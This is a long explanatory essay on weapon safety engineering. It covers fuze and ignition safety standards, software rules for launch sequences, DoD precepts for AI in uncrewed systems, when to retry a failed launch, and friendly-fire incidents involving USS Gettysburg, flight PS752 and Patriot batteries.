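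The current American fuze safety standard is MIL-STD-1316F, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2017 and revalidated in 2023. It requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. A different physical condition of launch must release each feature. For the eight-step missile, one condition might be the sustained acceleration of launch and the other the flow of air past the missile. Speed and acceleration do not count as different conditions, because a missile that accelerates also gains speed.

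A suitable condition rarely occurs by accident. If a crane drops the missile, the fuze undergoes a sharp shock but not several seconds of steady acceleration. One answer offered in *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a presentation on the same standard, is that disconnecting the missile's umbilical cable is an event, not an environment. The distinction is useful because a technician can unplug the cable in a workshop but could not reproduce a launch there by mistake.

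Designers must also minimise the single failures that could arm the fuze. Any that remain may be possible only very briefly, at or near the end of the intended arming delay, when the missile should be well clear of its crew. Even if every electrical safety feature fails, the fuze must not arm early. To check this, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to arming, and testers examine what happens when a safety feature is not working.

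Before the arming sequence begins, the standard also allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the safety system fails and lets the fuze arm or function. The limits are looser once the sequence starts.

Testing a fuze can be risky. The US Army's fuze safety reviewers prefer self-tests that only check whether circuits are continuous, without operating the safety features. This is sensible, because a test that runs part of a launch sequence can stop partway through, and the Niels Juel incident began with a mandatory test.

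NATO's rules follow the same approach. The European Defence Agency (2015) cited two NATO agreements, STANAG 4187 and STANAG 4368, as references for preventing accidental initiation of a munition's payload or propulsion. NATO's *AOP-4187* contains the fuze requirements, and the tests are in NATO's *Safety, Arming and Functioning Systems (SAF Systems) Testing Requirements* (2017).

Rocket motors have their own US Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-1901A, *Munition Rocket and Missile Motor Ignition System Design, Safety Criteria for* (2002), which is still current. It uses many of the same terms as the fuze standard, including independent safety features, common-mode failures and fail-safe design. It centers on the ignition safety device, which keeps firing energy away from the motor until launch.

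Ignition is harder to make safe than fuzing. A fuze can be designed to arm only after it senses the acceleration of launch, but the motor has to light before the missile accelerates. An ignition system therefore has to depend more on deliberate signals, which an electrical fault can imitate more easily than a launch.

### What independence buys

Failure probabilities multiply in a fuze as they do for interlocks in a row. If two independent safety features each wrongly permit arming in 1 case out of 1,000, both will do so in 1 case out of a million, so two fairly ordinary parts can meet the fuze standard's limit.

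Independence also makes the limit testable. To be 95% confident that a part's failure rate is at most 1 in *n*, engineers need about 3*n* trials without a failure. Testing the complete fuze against a limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials, which no programme could afford. Testing each feature against a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 for both.

However, these separate tests cannot reveal a common-cause failure. Suppose 1% of each feature's failures come from corrosion that disables both at once. The chance that both fail together is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the fuze's limit, although each feature would still pass its own test.

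Making both features ten times more reliable would reduce shared failures to about one in a million but would require ten times as many trials. Removing the shared cause is usually better, for instance by making the two features different, as with the paired locks on nuclear weapons.

### Sequences that stop halfway

Partial failures are also a software problem, because a computer has to keep track of which steps are complete. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), known as AOP-52, has a chapter of general design requirements for such software. It shares a few principles that bear directly on half-finished engagements with its main American counterpart, the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010). The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies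 similar principles in more detail to drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

The first principle is that software should enforce the order of the steps. The launcher for the eight-step missile should reject even a genuine "ignite" command if preparation has not finished. Under the unmanned-systems guide, firing a weapon takes at least two independent and unique messages in the proper order, each resulting from a separate action, so a repeated "arm" message cannot replace the "fire" message.

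Software should also start and restart in a safe state, and confirm that state before it powers anything dangerous. Restarting is harder than starting. If the launcher's computer crashes after the prepare step, the missile's battery is still running, so it isn't safe for the software to restart as if the missile were inactive. The guide recommends that a restart establish a "known, confirmed safe state" and notes that the system may need a record of its last known state to recover. That record should only be a starting point, since the missile's state may have changed while the computer was down.

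The system also has to remain safe when power fails, fluctuates or returns. A brief dip can be worse than a complete outage because it may reset the launcher's computer but leave the missile running on its own battery, so the two have different records of which step they have reached. Under the guide, neither starting nor restarting the system should cause movement or release energy that could hurt the crew.

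The last principle is that software should detect impossible states. If the rail switch indicates that the missile has left, but the missile is still sending data through its cable, at least one signal is wrong, and the software should stop the sequence and tell the crew. The guide also recommends that a vehicle reject any command that is invalid in its current state and that the operator be told immediately.

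A command that was valid when the operator sent it can also be wrong by the time it arrives. The guide suggests giving safety-related commands an expiry time and limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Without these limits, a "fire" command could wait in a queue while the radio link was down and take effect when the link returned, after the target had moved and a school bus had taken its place.

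### The precepts for unmanned systems

The unmanned-systems guide contains 36 precepts, or general safety principles, for managing, operating and designing such systems. The precepts are advisory, but a programme that departs from one should document its reasons and have the appropriate authority approve the added risk. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), excluded missiles, rockets and artillery from its definition of an unmanned system. Under that definition, the precepts would cover a drone boat that carries the eight-step missile, but not the missile itself.

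One of the guide's precepts is to consider a system unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. The same rule protects people near a launcher after an apparent misfire. Another precept is to load and energise weapons as late as possible. According to the guide, whether a state is safe also depends on what the system is doing. "Weapons armed" is unsafe during transport but safe during an engagement, "except to the enemy".

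The guide describes a poorly chosen safe state. When an uncrewed boat detected a snapped steering cable, it correctly switched to its preset response, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch could have prevented this. A shut-off would have left the boat adrift, which was a hazard in the Navy's 2025 tests, but a drifting boat is easier to approach than a spinning one.

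The 2021 edition added much more about AI. If a system can keep learning after its tests, its operator should be able to switch the learning off, and new behaviour should not affect safety functions until engineers have validated it. Otherwise, anything the system learned could invalidate the earlier tests, and two drones that started out identical could behave differently.

The guide also introduces the "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or simple software reviews what the complex software plans to do. For example, it might block any flight path that leaves a permitted area. Engineers can verify a rule like that even if they can't verify the model that proposed the path.

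One safety precept prohibits AI from controlling the hardware that ignites motors or releases weapons, and from bypassing the safety features for arming. Another allows autonomous functions to select and engage targets that an authorised person has predefined. The two are compatible if a learned model identifies the target and separate, fixed software sends the firing commands. That separation should stop a faulty model from igniting a motor in harbour. But if the fixed software fires whenever the model labels a target "hostile", the model still determines who gets attacked.

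The guide also recommends that the arm and fire messages not both originate on the launching platform. A drone that finds and attacks a target while out of contact would have trouble meeting that recommendation, unless a message sent before it lost contact counts as one of the two.

### Where the revision stands

The current edition of the general standard is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced the change to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. Under the plan, safety reviews of future weapons were to cover features such as "render safe", which makes a weapon harmless, and a pre-planned way to abort after launch.

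Both features would be valuable in a partial failure, but the published amendment does not seem to require a missile programme to provide them. It added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples of what a programme has to identify. Neither feature appears in the changes that Hales listed.

A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the department set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt an outside one. Federal policy favours outside standards where they are practical. The group identified 31 outside standards, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022. Among other shortcomings, that standard had no mandatory risk table and did not require approval before a system exposed people to a hazard.

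DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard of the same name. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then decide what an 882G would contain. DeLuca and Vega did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern learned software, although the working group's specialist members include the Pentagon's AI office. In June 2026, a standards catalogue still listed 882E with Change 1 as the current edition.

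### Rules for behaviour that engineers can specify

All these rules work best when engineers can specify what a function should do and then check by inspection that it does. They can do this for an interlock that opens after a certain acceleration or for software that rejects out-of-order commands, but much less well for an image classifier.

If the eight-step missile's classifier gets a criticality index of 1, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. The team can write the requirement "label tanks as tanks and nothing else as a tank", but it can't define a tank in terms of pixels, which is why it trained a model. It can inspect the architecture and read the code, but neither would show why the model mistook a tractor for a tank. The team could therefore finish every required analysis and still know little about misclassification, the error most likely to kill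 someone.

The Department of Defense acknowledges much of this in its unmanned-systems guide. Learned functions may not have a software specification to verify, and finite testing may not reveal every outcome. The guide also warns that current software safety analysis methods will probably become insufficient as autonomous functions grow more complex. In *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said that safety and testing techniques "will need to advance".

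Switching off learning solves only part of the problem. A classifier that has stopped learning usually gives the same answer for the same image, so its behaviour is repeatable. But the missile will encounter images that nobody tested, and engineers cannot list them all beforehand.

The guide's safeguard for a faulty classifier has a similar weakness. If the system detects a fault in its target classification, it should alert the operator and stop selecting or engaging targets autonomously. But when the classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, there may be no fault to detect, because the camera works, the software runs normally and its confidence score is high. The guide also suggests rejecting predictions outside the model's confidence limits and referring them to a person, but this helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

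Adding a second classifier would not necessarily provide the independence that makes fuzes safe. Two models trained on the same pictures are likely to share some mistakes, because neither was trained on the kinds of tractor missing from those pictures. If each model mislabels 1 tractor in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel the same tractor only once in 10,000 times. But if half of those mistakes are shared, both will mislabel about 1 tractor in 200.

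## When is it safe to retry a failed launch?

If a missile does not launch, the crew can try again with the same missile or another. Whatever stopped the first attempt may also stop the second, just as whatever defeats one safety feature in a fuze may defeat the other. Retrying is also risky because the first attempt may have worked without anyone knowing, or may be about to work. Some crews have only seconds to decide, but the problem is easier to understand if we first assume there is time to check.

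### Why crews wait

To protect people from a late launch, military manuals mainly require them to wait. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *LAAD Gunner's Handbook*, a hangfire in the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, can last "up to several minutes". A Stinger can also be a dud, meaning that it leaves its tube but falls to the ground a short distance away because its flight motor did not ignite. After a hangfire, misfire or dud, everyone must move at least 366 metres away, and nobody may approach the missile for at least 60 minutes.

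Waiting an hour makes sense, even though it is far longer than "several minutes". Very long delays are probably too rare to measure well, and on a training range an hour's wait is minor compared with a death.

The gunner keeps the trigger pressed and continues to track the target for another 3 to 5 seconds, so that a missile that launches slightly late still leaves in the right direction. If the missile still hasn't launched, the gunner releases the trigger and removes the battery unit.

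A US Army vehicle manual, *TM 9-2350-230-12*, describes a misfire as not dangerous in itself, but requires crews to treat a machine gun misfire as a hangfire until they have ruled out a hangfire.

With guns, waiting too long can also be dangerous. A barrel that has fired many rounds may be hot enough to set off the round inside it, which gunners call a cook-off. If an M2 heavy machine gun with a hot barrel fails to fire, the crew has to wait 5 seconds in case of a hangfire and then extract the round within the next 5. If they can't, they have to keep the cover closed while the barrel cools.

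Larger guns have their own versions of this rule. *Gunnery Officer*, a naval guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a ten-minute safe time that starts when the round enters the chamber. The crew must spend 30 seconds of that time waiting before opening the breech.

| Weapon | Situation | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger missile | Hangfire, misfire or dud | At least 60 minutes before anyone approaches | U.S. Marine Corps |
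| M2 heavy machine gun | First failure to fire | 5 seconds before a retry | U.S. Marine Corps |
| M2 heavy machine gun | Hot barrel, round still inside after 10 seconds | At least 5 minutes with the cover closed | U.S. Marine Corps |
| M240B machine gun | Hot barrel, round still inside after 10 seconds | 15 minutes before further action | U.S. Marine Corps |
| Naval gun | Misfire | 30 seconds after the last attempt before opening the breech | FAS |
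| Army vehicle's gun | Explosive round stuck in a hot weapon for 5 minutes | 2 hours away from the area | *TM 9-2350-230-12* |

These waits range from 5 seconds to 2 hours, so no single figure would suit every weapon. *Range Safety* (U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) tells units to follow the misfire procedure in each weapon's manual.

They also make the whole regulation advisory for deployed units in combat. The Army Study Guide's *Misfire Procedures for the M72 Series LAW*, an unofficial copy of army instructions for a light anti-tank rocket, requires the firer to wait during training. In combat, where an enemy tank may be more dangerous to the firer than a hangfire, the firer tries again and then picks up another launcher.

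A launcher with nobody nearby doesn't need an hour's wait to protect its crew, but its software still has to determine whether the first missile is about to launch. The software can send a second command within milliseconds unless a designer has built in a delay.

### When the reply goes missing

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for decades in remote procedure calls, which Birrell and Nelson describe in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*. In such a call, a program on one computer asks another computer to do something and waits for a reply. If none arrives, the caller is in the same position as a crew that receives no launch report. An internet standard reproduced in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia* therefore warns programmers not to assume that the other computer did nothing.

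Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* lists three promises that a system can make about such a call:

- With "at least once", the sender repeats the command until it gets a reply. The command will run if the other computer can run it, but it may run several times.
- With "at most once", the command never runs twice, but it may not run at all.
- With "exactly once", the command runs one time only.

Oracle's system guarantees "at least once", so its commands may be repeated and have to be idempotent, or harmless to repeat, like the shop's charge in the earlier payment example. For a weapon, "at least once" favours the "always" requirement, that it fires when ordered, while "at most once" favours the "never" requirement, that it doesn't fire without authorization.

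The usual way to ensure that a command runs "at most once" is to give every command a number. The receiver records the numbers of the commands it has carried out and ignores any that arrive again. But if a launcher's computer crashes after a launch and loses the number, it may treat the repeated command as new. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, running a command exactly once therefore requires both computers to keep their records on disk and the sender to keep retrying indefinitely.

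Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski developed a method that detects duplicate messages even when the receiver has stored nothing about the sender. It relies on roughly synchronized clocks. In their measurements, calls with duplicate detection were no slower than calls without it, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out of a launcher.

Whether a command is safe to repeat often depends on how its designer words it:

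| Command | Effect of sending it twice |
|---|---|
| "Report your state" | The sender gets two reports, and the weapon does not change |
| "Clear the target data" | The data are gone after the first command, and the second does nothing |
| "Turn the launcher 10 degrees left" | The launcher turns 20 degrees |
| "Point the launcher at bearing 090" | The launcher ends up at 090 either way |
| "Launch the next missile" | Two missiles leave |
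| "Launch missile 3" | At most one missile leaves, but it may leave late |

Naming a specific missile in the launch command prevents a double launch, because each missile can launch only once. Repeating the command can still be dangerous. If missile 3 doesn't respond to the first command but launches on a second one sent a minute later, the target may have moved. A request for the missile's state is safe to repeat, so it is the natural thing to send first when a launch confirmation doesn't arrive.

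Even good record-keeping cannot guarantee exactly one launch. A launcher's computer can record that it sent the ignition signal, but only a sensor on the launcher can confirm that the missile left. If the igniter is dead, repeating the command will not launch the missile.

### A thousand reported failures

Suppose launchers across a fleet report 1,000 failed launches (all figures here are invented). In 980 cases, the missile is still in its tube. In the other 20, the missile launched, but its confirmation was lost or late. The commander wanted one missile each time, and a retry uses the missile in the next tube.

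The crews could always retry immediately, never retry, or check the tube first and retry only if the check shows that the missile is still there. Suppose the check detects 18 of the 20 launches but shows a full tube for the other 2. It also confirms 950 of the 980 real failures and gives no clear answer for the other 30, so the crews hold fire in those cases.

The result also depends on why the launches failed. If every cause was temporary or affected only the first missile, every retry works. But if half of the real failures have a persistent cause that also stops the next missile, such as a broken cable that serves both tubes, only half of the retries after real failures work.

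| Policy | Double launches | Missed launches if every retry works | Missed launches if half the faults persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry immediately | 20 | 0 | 490 |
| Retry after a check | 2 | 30 | 505 |
| Never retry | 0 | 980 | 980 |

If every retry works, the check prevents 18 double launches but causes 30 missed ones. It is worth making if a double launch is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed one, which is probably true near a shipping lane and may be false on a ship under attack. With persistent faults, the check causes only 15 more missed launches than an immediate retry, because the other 15 retries it prevents would have failed anyway. The check is then worth making even if a double launch is slightly less bad than a missed one.

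Never retrying is much harder to justify on these figures. Compared with checking first, it prevents only 2 more double launches but misses at least 475 more launches. It makes sense when a second missile could be catastrophic or when the crew has no reliable way to check.

The persistent faults halve the benefit of an immediate retry, but the retry still causes 20 double launches, because those 20 launchers work and have already fired once. If all 980 real failures had persistent causes, an immediate retry would recover no launches and still send 20 unwanted missiles.

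The share of apparent failures that were actually launches also matters. It is 2% in this example, but it was about a third in the earlier example of a remote launcher with an unreliable radio link. At that rate, retrying immediately would cause one double launch for every two launches it recovered, even if every retry worked.

The example leaves out hangfires, in which a missile launches late. The missile may still be in its tube when the crew checks, then launch a minute later, after the crew has fired a second one. The crew therefore has to confirm both that the missile is still there and that the first attempt is over. Depending on the weapon, that may require removing power, cancelling the old command and waiting for the time given in the manual.

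Further retries are also less likely to work, because each failed attempt is evidence that the fault is persistent. Suppose a temporary fault has an 80% chance of clearing before each new attempt, and half of the 980 real failures are still persistent. The first retry works in 392 cases, or 40%. Of the 588 launchers that fail again, only 98 have a temporary fault, so the second retry works 13% of the time. The third works about 3% of the time.

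### Conditions for a defensible retry

The example and the manuals suggest five conditions that a retry should meet:

1. The crew or the software knows the state of the first attempt. It has confirmed that the missile is still in the launcher and that the first command can no longer take effect.
2. There is a reason to think the cause was temporary, or the second attempt does not depend on the part that failed. A power dip that has ended would qualify, but an unexplained failure would not. On training ranges, the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps prohibit firing any ammunition that someone has found to be defective.
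3. Somebody or something has identified the target afresh. An identification from several minutes ago describes what was there then.
4. The original authority still covers a second attempt. Permission to fire one missile is not automatically permission to fire two, and permission to attack before noon does not cover a retry at five past.
5. There is a limit on attempts, set before the first one. When the weapon reaches it, it goes to its safe state and someone looks for the cause.

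The Stinger's identification equipment is a good model for the first condition. The gunner sends a radio challenge to an aircraft and listens for tones. If the aircraft sends no reply or a wrong one, the gunner hears a string of short beeps, which means "unknown" rather than "hostile". If there is no tone at all, the equipment has failed or isn't connected. The gunner can therefore tell whether the aircraft didn't reply or the equipment isn't working, a distinction that a crew with a missing launch confirmation often can't make.

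The handbook also supports the third and fourth conditions. Before firing, the gunner has to identify the aircraft positively and follow the current weapons control status, a standing order on how freely crews may fire. If commanders have tightened that order since the first attempt, the old permission no longer applies. The U.S. Marine Corps also limits quick retries with the M2 machine gun. If a gun with a cold barrel fails a second time, the crew has to open and inspect it.

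The crew should first determine the state and cause of the failure, then identify the target just before the second attempt, because a target identification gets older while the crew investigates the fault. If the missile turns out to be fine but the target has gone, the crew has lost only a few minutes of work.

Fixed software can enforce most of the first and last conditions by refusing a second launch until the tube sensor confirms that the missile is there, and by counting attempts. Judging the cause is harder, although software can treat every unexplained fault as persistent. Checking the target and the authority is hardest. A semi-autonomous weapon can refer both checks to its operator, but an autonomous one has to identify the target again itself, and a trained model that mislabelled an object once may well do so again.

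These conditions would slow down a crew under attack but need not paralyse it, because the crew can meet several of them in advance. For example, it can get permission to fire up to two missiles and arrange for the second to use a separate power supply. During the attack, the crew would then mainly have to check the tube and the target.

### Why missile defence fires more than once

The strongest case for automatic retries comes from missile defence, where doctrine normally calls for firing several interceptors at one incoming missile. Warrior Maven's *Navy develops mathematical formula to intercept enemy missile attacks at sea*, which criticises the doctrine, gives the standard number as two, and often three, for each ballistic missile.

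In a salvo, the defenders launch all the interceptors before they know whether the first has hit. The second launch is not strictly a retry, because nothing has failed yet. But the defenders accept unnecessary launches to avoid missing the target, much as "at least once" delivery allows repeated commands to avoid losing one.

If each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying the target and they fail independently, *n* interceptors destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) pointed out that the effectiveness claimed for the American defence against intercontinental missiles, well into the "high 90s", assumed four interceptors per target. By this formula, four interceptors have a 97% chance of destroying the target if each has a 58% chance.

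The US has tested the idea by firing two interceptors at one intercontinental missile. The second was meant to hit the missile if the first missed, or otherwise to target what remained. According to SOFREP's *US mainland missile defense system successfully intercepts intercontinental ballistic missile in test*, General Samuel Greaves said the result was evidence that the "salvo doctrine" was practicable. The test showed that two interceptors can work together, but one success is very little evidence of how often both would miss for the same reason.

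With more time, the defenders can fire, assess the result, and then decide whether to fire again. Atkinson and Kress analyse this tactic, called shoot-look-shoot, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*. Suppose an interceptor works 70% of the time. A salvo of two destroys the target 91% of the time. Shoot-look-shoot with at most two interceptors also reaches 91% if the assessment is perfect, but it uses only 1.3 on average. If the defenders mistake one miss in ten for a hit, its success rate drops to about 89%.

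*Effective VLS Defensive Firing Policies*, a study of how American warships could use their limited stock of missiles, found that when all the interceptors are the same, the number of shots per salvo should never decrease. If each interceptor is reliable enough, the ship should fire one at a time until its last opportunity. This makes sense because only an early miss leaves time for another shot. But looking to see whether a shot hit takes time, and Pryluk, Shima and Golan, in *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, studied an alternative for cases where there isn't enough time to do so.

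Automatic repeat shots meet some of the five conditions fairly easily. Commanders can authorise a fixed number of interceptors per target in advance, which settles both who approves the shots and how many are allowed. The supply of interceptors also sets a limit. In 2012, an attack by eight or more missiles would have left at least one missile facing fewer than four interceptors. The exact state of the first attempt also matters less when the defenders want two launches anyway. A mistaken third launch mainly wastes an interceptor, provided the debris falls somewhere empty.

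The condition about the cause is harder to meet, because the formula assumes independent failures and wrong tracking data could defeat every interceptor at once. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* separates the chance of detecting, tracking and classifying a warhead from the chance that an interceptor destroys it. If a shared fault defeats all four interceptors from the earlier example in 10% of attacks, and each one's overall success rate stays at 58%, the salvo's success rate falls from 97% to about 89%. Firing a hundred interceptors would not raise it above 90%.

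(The formula also assumes that each shot either destroys the target or leaves it untouched. *Notes on Firing Theory* calls this assumption "often not realistic", although practically all such analysis relies on it. A damaged missile may break into pieces, and the next interceptor may go for the wrong one.)

The need to identify the target again is the main limit on automatic repeat shots. Few harmless objects resemble a warhead falling from space towards a city, so a second look would rarely change the decision to fire. Aircraft are more likely to be misidentified at first, and a second shot makes the target more likely to be destroyed whether or not the identification was right. If the defenders mistake an airliner for an attacker, one interceptor that works 70% of the time leaves the airliner a 30% chance of escape, and an automatic second shot cuts that to 9%.

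## What happens when a failed step must be handled in seconds?

A crew under attack may have no time to double-check a target's identity, and sometimes barely has time to identify it at all. The best-documented cases are from the Red Sea in 2024, Tehran in 2020 and Iraq in 2003. Each time, air defenders had already lost contact with their commanders or some of their means of telling friend from enemy, but the engagement continued, and their missiles brought down three military jets and an airliner in total.

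### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for a group of American warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the cruiser's crew expected.

The crew had several ways of telling a returning jet from a missile, but most were not working properly. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times. The identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had been failing on and off for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that it sometimes displayed out-of-date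 replies or failed to match them to the shared radar picture. The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the strikes. During the evening, commanders sent more of the jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. This change surprised the ship's captain so much that he called his superiors. His crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

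Two F/A-18 Super Hornets therefore appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for threats. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles, one at each jet. (It was already 22 December in the Red Sea, the date the Navy gives.) The two men in the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was going after a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

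Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At 11:25, the carrier group's lawyer had noticed friendly tracks on what the group had labelled a cruise missile, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Some calls to cease fire apparently did go out, because The War Zone reported that people ignored or did not hear them. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

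The reason the second missile missed is less clear. The pilot it was chasing switched on his afterburners and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it, and exploded in the water. Days later, Fox News reported that the Navy was investigating whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. Neither Marine Corps Times nor The War Zone mentions such a step in its account of the finished investigation, so the pilot may have outflown a missile that was losing speed.

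The ship's crew aimed the second missile at a different aircraft, so the launch was not a retry, but the same faulty picture caused both mistakes. The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode before the second one left the ship, so a warning in that short gap might have stopped the second launch. A cease-fire order at 11:25 would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it might have spared the second and would have protected the third.

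### What the Navy found

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training with the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning roughly that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. One official in the group told investigators he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days.

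The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but did not blame him alone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. Officials repeatedly called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

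That seems right, because the most useful information for the operators was that their IFF was unreliable. They needed to know this before the attack, and using it during the attack would have taken no time. Suppose that 20 friendly jets and 2 enemy missiles approach a ship (invented figures). If the IFF misses only 1 jet in 50, the crew can expect 2 missiles and 0.4 jets not to answer, so an object that does not answer is a missile five times in six. If a fault makes the IFF miss half the jets, 2 missiles and 10 jets do not answer. An object that does not answer is then a missile only one time in six, but the operator sees the same "unknown" symbol in both cases.

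### Flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defences on their highest alert but kept the airspace over Tehran open. One of its mobile air defence units, a Russian-made SA-15, stood west of the city, near the path of flights from the international airport. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off at 6:12 a.m. and crashed six minutes later, killing all 176 people aboard.

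The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a chain of four errors. After the air-defence unit moved, its crew failed to realign it with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees from its true direction. (Iran's final report, in 2021, changed the figure to 105.) The airliner was southeast of the unit, at 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly the direction an attack from Iraq would come from. He tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then classified the airliner as a threat and fired without receiving an answer.

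The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives these times from Iran's final report.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it, but the message does not reach the centre | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner | 60 |
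| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 73 |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground | 267 |

An Iranian general said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. On these figures, the operator waited 20 seconds for an answer and then fired.

Iran prohibited operators from firing if they could not reach the coordination centre and had received no command to fire. This default to hold fire seems to have existed only as a procedure, with nothing in the launcher to enforce it. Procedures and training are the weakest kind of safety measure in the American order of preference.

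The second launch was a retry. The operator saw that his target was still flying and fired again 13 seconds after the first missile exploded. Canada's experts classed this as shoot-look-shoot, a tactic also used in missile defence to save interceptors. But he checked only whether the first missile had worked, and the centre still hadn't told him what the target was. The experts also thought he could probably have aborted after a launch by cutting off the missile's radar guidance before it hit.

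### Canada's objections

Canada's investigators, who had access to classified material, accepted much of this account. They thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and they found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack. But they did not accept that his errors were enough to explain it.

One objection to Iran's account is that misalignment causes an error in direction, which would not change an object's apparent speed or make a climbing airliner look as if it were descending. Iran did not explain how the operator had taken the airliner's speed and climb into account, if he had that information. The investigators did not know how precisely the unit measured height. They also doubted that a move of only 100 metres, which Iran blamed for the misalignment, would normally require realignment.

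They were equally sceptical of Iran's claim that the unit had been on standby from that move, at 4:54 a.m., until five minutes before flight 752 took off. A unit on the highest alert was unlikely to have switched off its radar. If the radar was on, it should have detected four other airliners that left the airport after 4:54, all of which would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. His commanders would then have had several chances to notice the error before the unit fired.

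The investigators could not confirm that the operator ever tried to send the lost message. An outage should have affected other units too, but Iran did not report this. The investigators found no evidence of jamming and considered an overloaded network or command post more likely, but in that case Iran had to explain why there was no adequate backup. Iran's accident board had declared military actions outside the scope of its inquiry. According to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021), Canada first responded that Iran's report made no attempt to answer critical questions.

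Canada was not a neutral party, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations from Iran. Its investigators also had no access to the unit's crew or recorders. Still, its argument about the four earlier flights depends on ordinary departure times and on the assumption that the unit was switched on. If it was, the failure began before the 43 seconds, and the crew and its commanders had more than an hour to find the fault.

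### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American jet, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the incidents. The Patriot system had classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The board could not establish every cause, but it identified three weaknesses.

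The first was the IFF system then in use, Mode IV, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Second, Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft, and some had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters. Third, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

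Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in Iraq, the Patriots faced 9 ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones. A few hundred test flights might not produce a single error of this kind.

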